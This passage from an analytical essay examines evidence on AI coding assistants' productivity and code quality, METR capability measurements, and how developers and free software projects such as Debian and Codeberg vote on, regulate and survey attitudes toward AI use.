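The evidence on quality is less clear. In a 2025 experiment, Markus Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a program, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other developers then extended the results without AI. Those who used the assistant worked about 30 per cent faster, and their code was not significantly harder to extend. This is good evidence that code written with AI need not be hard to maintain, but the experiment used one small program, and the second group started work soon after the first had finished.

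Records of everyday work show worse results. A study by He and colleagues found that projects using Cursor had more complex code and more warnings from code analysers, even after their gain in output had disappeared. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. These records don't show which mistakes came from the model and which came from people in a hurry. Employers that reward engineers for token use or lines of code can expect more mistakes of both kinds.

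### What coding agents could do by late 2026

The models in METR's first trial were much weaker than those of late 2026. METR rates a model by the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This length was about an hour for the best Claude model available when the first trial began. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

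In November 2026, METR published a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even there, the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

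Newer models are also still making people faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment measures the improvement between the two models, not the full effect of using AI.

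Companies find that agents do less well on their own work than on benchmarks. OpenAI announced in September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In November it reported that agents had completed 46 per cent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but had failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that agents could complete 80 per cent of the time. Those based on METR's benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

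Naam concludes that the benchmarks are misleading. They are a misleading guide to a whole job, because a benchmark task comes with complete instructions and an automatic check, and much of an engineer's work does not. But some free software work does resemble a benchmark task. An agent is very well suited to fixing a bug that anyone can reproduce in a program with good tests, but not to deciding whether Node.js needs a virtual file system.

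### Which sceptical claims survive

Programmers who refuse AI because they think it can't handle real software are mistaken, and have been since at least early 2026. METR's first trial remains good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but it no longer supports the claim that AI slows experienced developers down, because later studies mostly point to a gain. The benefits of agents also seem to last, at least over the four months that Microsoft's researchers observed.

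Sceptics have a stronger case when they distrust people's estimates of their own speed or doubt that agents multiply what a company delivers. Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12 per cent is far below the doubling that workers reported to METR, though part of that gap may come from asking about value instead of finished tasks. The sceptics' concerns about review and judgement have also held up. Nobody has followed generated code for long enough to know what it costs to maintain over ten years.

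A volunteer who refuses AI will probably finish fewer changes, but that may be worthwhile if they volunteer in order to write code. An employer has a stronger reason to want the extra output. But the evidence gives it little reason to dismiss an engineer who works well without AI, particularly if the rest of the team is already waiting for code reviews.

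## How many hold each view: votes, project policies and surveys

Programmers on both sides write so much about AI that it is hard to tell how many people agree with each. Votes, project rules and surveys are better evidence, although at first they seem to conflict. Codeberg's members voted by five to two to exclude AI-generated projects, but most of the popular projects that have a rule about AI permit it, and 83 per cent of respondents to one of the largest developer surveys use it at work.

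### Debian's ballot

Debian's vote of August 2026 is the most informative of these, because voters ranked the options instead of picking one. The ballot had eight proposals, labelled A to H, and "none of the above", which would have left the project without an official position. Of Debian's 1,045 developers, 425 voted.

Debian counts such ballots by comparing the options two at a time. Debian (2026) reports that 281 voters ranked Proposal E, which permits AI, above "none of the above", 126 ranked it below, and 18 had no preference between the two. There were nine options, and an option that beats all eight others wins the vote, as E did. Debian has further rules for when no option does this because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it did not need them here.

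| Proposal | What it would have done | Votes for it and for "none" | Votes for it and for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban contributions written with AI | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| B | Permit AI, with disclosure and other conditions | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| C | Ask everyone to avoid AI, and require people to write their own messages | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| D | Permit AI, with labels on AI-assisted work | 259–146 | 115–232 |
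| E (winner) | Permit AI without endorsing it | 281–126 | – |
| F | Permit AI but encourage people to avoid it | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| G | Ban generated output but allow AI for research | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| H | Condemn AI's effect on the climate but ban nothing | 225–176 | 154–244 |

Proposal A would have changed Debian's Social Contract, so it needed three times as many votes as "none". It fell well short of even a simple majority and lost to every other proposal.

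Help Net Security reported that Debian's developers had "rejected an LLM ban", which is true of Proposal A. Proposal G, which would have kept generated output out of Debian's own work, beat "none" by 213 to 192 but failed because most voters preferred E. If G had been the only proposal, and people had ranked it against "none" as they did here, it would have passed. How many Debian voters want a ban therefore depends on which ban they are offered and what else is on the ballot. About a third of them preferred A to no decision, and half preferred G.

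Proposal H, which called the climate damage from language models a "deal-breaker", also beat "none", by 225 to 176, even though the electorate chose to permit AI. H banned nothing, so a voter could want Debian both to allow the models and to condemn them. At least 81 voters preferred both E and H to "none", because 281 preferred E to "none" and 225 preferred H to "none", which adds up to 81 more than the number who voted. Similarly, 244 voters preferred E to H, so at least 44 must have ranked E above H and H above "none". The real figures could be much higher, but nobody can work them out from the totals alone.

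The 154 people who preferred H, the climate statement, to E can't all be opponents of permitting AI, because Raphaël Hertzog was one of them and he wanted Debian to permit it. He put B and D at the top because they clearly accepted AI contributions and still acknowledged the concerns about how companies build the models. F and H came next. He placed E lower because he thought it ignored those concerns, but still above "none", and he put G, A and C at the bottom.

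Ranking H above "none" doesn't prove that someone dislikes AI, either. Some voters may have wanted Debian to take any position. Others may worry about the climate but object to Debian making statements about it. Proposal F is perhaps a better guide to opinion on AI, because it discouraged AI without making such a dramatic claim. Nearly as many voters ranked F above "none" as ranked the winner above it.

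The number of developers who seconded each proposal was a poor guide to the result. Proposal H had the most seconders and finished fifth. Developers second a proposal to get it onto the ballot, and sometimes do so for texts they disagree with. According to Debian's list, Pierre-Elliott Bécue seconded Proposal A, which contained a ban, although his own Proposal D opposed one.

Almost three in five developers didn't vote, and the 281 who preferred E to "none" are only 27 per cent of the membership. Some of the nonvoters are probably no longer active, and some may have been content with any outcome. The ballot was secret, so the votes are likely to be more honest than the arguments on Debian's mailing lists. Hertzog was glad of the secrecy, because he has friends in Debian on every side and hesitated before publishing his own opinion.

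### Codeberg's vote

A month earlier, Codeberg's members had voted on whether to exclude projects written mostly by language models. Codeberg reports 358 votes in favour, 144 against and 14 abstentions, so 71 per cent of those who took a side supported exclusion. About half of the active members voted, which suggests that Codeberg has a little over a thousand active members, about as many as Debian has developers.

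Debian's developers have passed a long examination of their skills and knowledge of licences, and most joined to work on the distribution. Codeberg's voters, by contrast, joined an association that runs a non-profit alternative to GitHub. People who do that are more likely than most programmers to distrust large technology companies such as Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI. Far more people keep code on Codeberg than belong to the association, and only members could vote.

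The questions also differed, since Debian's developers were deciding how they and their colleagues may work, while Codeberg's members were deciding what to host on servers paid for by donations. A Codeberg member who uses a coding agent every day could reasonably refuse to pay for storing thousands of generated projects that nobody else uses. Codeberg's members could only agree, disagree or abstain. If they had also been able to rank a limit on storage, some of the 358 might have preferred it, in the same way that many Debian voters who would have accepted Proposal G preferred E.

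The same assembly passed a second motion, which promised that Codeberg would never train language models on its users' code and declared such models "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". That declaration is a much broader condemnation than the hosting rule, and Codeberg describes the second motion as the less controversial of the two. But members had to vote on the promise and the declaration together, so the result doesn't show how many agree with the declaration.

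### What projects write down

Votes like these are rare, because in most free software projects the maintainers simply write the rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, conducted the largest study of these rules so far. They started with the 2,000 GitHub repositories that had the most stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Each repository needed at least 100 recorded changes, one of them in 2026. The researchers then looked for rules in three places:

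- Files devoted to AI policy, which 33 repositories had.
- General guides for contributors. Of 1,428 guides, 317 mentioned AI, and the researchers read those and found real policies in 228.
- Instruction files for coding agents. Of 775 such files, 118 contained the word "policy", and 34 of these had rules for contributors.

Some repositories had rules in more than one place, so this came to 245 repositories. The researchers added 36 well-known projects and organisations by hand, including Zig and the Linux kernel, for a total of 281 policies. They divided the policies among themselves and sorted them by what each one allowed. To check consistency, two researchers separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90 per cent of the answers.

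Of the policies studied, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code, and 14.9 per cent, or 42 policies, forbid it. Only 15 forbid AI in every kind of contribution. Most of the permission is grudging or at least conditional. Just over 7 per cent of policies encourage AI, and some of those belong to projects that make AI tools, such as PicoClaw, whose developers say they built much of it with AI. Two-thirds (67.3 per cent) require a high level of human involvement, which usually means that contributors must understand and test what they submit. Nearly half require people to disclose that they used AI. The developers of Requests, a popular Python library, instead tell contributors to remove any tag crediting a model as co-author.

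Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code. Of the policies, 27.8 per cent forbid AI-written comments and discussion, and only half as many explicitly permit them. A project may accept an AI-generated patch but require its author to answer questions personally, as Rust does. This seems sensible, since maintainers have to spend their evenings answering those messages.

These percentages leave out most of the popular projects. Hora and colleagues found no policy in 1,755 of the 2,000 repositories, or 88 per cent. Even if all 42 bans came from those 2,000 repositories, they would cover only about 2 per cent of them. Contributors to a project without a policy can presumably use AI without breaking a rule, but that doesn't mean the maintainers approve. The maintainers may have received too few generated patches to need a rule, or they may have published one on a website that the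 search didn't cover.

The study started from GitHub, which probably makes free software look more permissive than it is. Projects that have moved to Codeberg or SourceHut because they dislike GitHub's AI products could be included only if the researchers added them. One of the three researchers, Stefano Zacchiroli, also seconded Debian's permissive Proposal B, but the team has published its data, so readers can check the classifications for bias.

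It is harder to tell whether projects are becoming more or less strict. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), a smaller study of 1,000 repositories, found that 78 per cent of 118 policies allowed AI. The researchers take the larger study's later, higher figure as a sign that projects are not moving towards restriction. But the smaller study counted policies that merely discouraged AI as negative, while the larger one counted only those that forbade it, and this alone could explain the difference. Of 92 files devoted to AI policy in a wider search, maintainers created 84 in 2026, and they have already revised about half. Most of the revisions they explained added or tightened a rule, such as a demand for proof that a change works, but the developers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed their ban on generated pull requests.

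### A collected list and a moderators' ban

Earlier in the year, RedMonk, a firm of analysts who study software developers, had also compiled open-source projects' AI policies, in *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026). The author collected every policy she could find and asked readers to send more. The list grew from 32 organisations to more than 80, of which 72 had a formal policy. In Hora and colleagues' sample, only one popular project in eight had one. RedMonk's method probably explains the gap, because people notice a project that has announced a policy and have no reason to write in about one that hasn't.

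Such a list can't show how common each view is, but it helps show who adopts bans and why. Like Hora and colleagues, RedMonk found that most formal policies permit AI on conditions. Bans first clustered in low-level software such as operating systems and drivers, where few people are qualified to review a change. They have since spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP, to game engines, and to Forgejo, the software that Codeberg runs on. Most policies focus more on quality and reviewers' time than on copyright. This fits what maintainers say about their workload and suggests that projects could drop some bans if generated patches became easier to review.

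In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open source software, adopted a stricter AI policy than almost any project has. They barred posts about any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI", according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026). A project must now also be at least a year old and have about three contributors, so a package that one person had maintained alone for nine years, without any AI, no longer qualified. More than a dozen people asked whether the ban covered the Linux kernel. Because the moderators couldn't distinguish AI translation from AI writing, they also told people who don't write in English to find another community.

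The forum's members did not vote on these rules. Another moderator objected to the language rule and had learned of the changes only from an automatic notification. The ban is therefore weak evidence of what the forum's readers think, and better evidence of how tired its moderators were. They estimated that they were getting 20 requests a day for exceptions, and they now permanently ban anyone who sends one after trying to post. Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the rules, admitted that there was no objective way to apply them.

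### What surveys of developers find

Most programmers don't belong to Debian or Codeberg, and many never contribute to free software, so the best evidence about them comes from surveys. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest every year. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of those who answered a question about using AI in their work, 62 per cent were favourable, 15 per cent neutral and 22 per cent unfavourable, including 7 per cent who were very unfavourable.

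| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| View them favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| View them unfavourably | – | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | Not comparable |

Most of the earlier figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 2023 figure for favourable views is from Tech.co's *Survey*, and the figures for distrust are from ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. The 2026 figure of 83 per cent for use is from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

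The table is more reliable for broad patterns than for small changes. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents choose to take part, and that frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to hear about the survey. The question about use also changed in 2026, from using AI in one's "development process" to using it in one's job. The small rises in use and approval since 2025 may therefore mean very little. The increase in unfavourable views between 2024 and 2025 is larger and harder to dismiss, though changes in the survey may have contributed to it.

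Stack Overflow's claim that trust in AI rose sharply is misleading because it asked different questions in 2025 and 2026. It announced that more than 87 per cent of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". In 2025 it asked how far people trusted or distrusted AI's accuracy, and in 2026 it asked when they trusted it. The 87 per cent includes 16 per cent who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, many of whom might have said a year earlier that they distrusted it. The most common answer by far, from 48 per cent, was that they trust AI when they can easily verify the output. Only 7 per cent trust it for many tasks that include important decisions, and 12 per cent don't trust it for most work.

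Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives hours of use only for people who already use AI daily, so it does not support the claim that 80 per cent of all respondents use AI for at least an hour a day. Daily use is still common among people who use coding assistants or agents, at 73 per cent.

### Why use and distrust can rise together

Between 2024 and 2025, use of AI grew by about a quarter and distrust of it grew by about half. Among students, the share using AI rose from 63 per cent to 73 over the same period, but the share with a favourable view of it fell from 72 per cent to 53.

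One explanation is that people who start using AI later are less keen on it. Suppose 60 out of 100 developers use AI and 20 of them distrust it. The next year, employers require 20 more developers to use it, and 15 of these distrust it. Use rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and distrust among users rises from 33 to 44 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The mandates at Shopify and Microsoft began in 2025, so something like this probably happened, but the survey's headline figures don't separate people who chose to use AI from those who were told to.

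Experience can also make people more wary. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of respondents to the 2025 survey complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45 per cent said that debugging generated code took more time. People who have never used a model haven't had to find its mistakes. A programmer can spend many hours doing so and still think the tool worth using, because checking an answer is often quicker than working it out.

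This kind of distrust is part of using the tools well and has little to do with refusing AI on principle. Debian and the Linux kernel require contributors to review everything a model produces, and a programmer who says "I don't trust it" may only mean that they test the code it writes.

People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. In a smaller survey from early 2026, described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust was the main obstacle to learning with AI for 47 per cent of weekly users and 38 per cent of daily users. This doesn't show that use creates trust, because people who trust AI may use it more, and those who have been let down by it may cut back.

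Programmers, like projects, distinguish between tasks. According to Ardan Labs, 75 per cent of respondents in 2026 found AI useful for writing code, but 46 per cent did not use it for communicating with people and had no plans to, which is in line with many projects' rule against generated messages.

If the survey is roughly right, a substantial minority of working programmers oppose AI. The 22 per cent with an unfavourable view are a smaller share than the third of Debian voters who preferred Proposal A to no decision. One would expect this difference, since volunteers can refuse AI without risking their salaries. But the figures measure different things, and someone with an unfavourable view of AI may still oppose a ban.

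### People nobody has counted

None of this evidence includes people who leave. Antoine Le Gonidec resigned from Debian after its vote, but nobody appears to have counted how many others did, how many programmers never applied to join a project because of its rule, or how many people have moved their code away from Codeberg.

These departures can distort later results. When opponents of AI leave a project that permits it, the remaining members look more united, even if none of them has changed their mind. The same happens when a ban leads people who want to use AI to leave. If Debian and Codeberg repeat their votes in two years, both could get larger majorities for their current rules.

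Surveys of working developers have the same problem. People who gave up programming because of AI, or who never found a first job, are unlikely to answer them. Stack Overflow's survey had more than 49,000 responses in 2025 and fewer than 31,000 in 2026. Nobody knows whether those who dropped out were mainly enthusiasts who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site, or critics who are tired of the subject. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the questions about attitudes and trust.

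Surveys also measure people's reasons poorly. In 2025, 62 per cent of respondents said they would still turn to another person when they had ethical or security concerns about code, but the question combined the two. Someone worried about a password leaking would have given the same answer as someone who objects to how companies trained the model. Better models might ease the first concern but would not address the second.

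Researchers could learn more about the people who left free software projects, because public records show who contributed and when they stopped. They could ask everyone who stopped within a year of a new AI policy why they left. They would also need to ask people who left similar projects without a policy, since volunteers regularly leave for reasons unrelated to AI.
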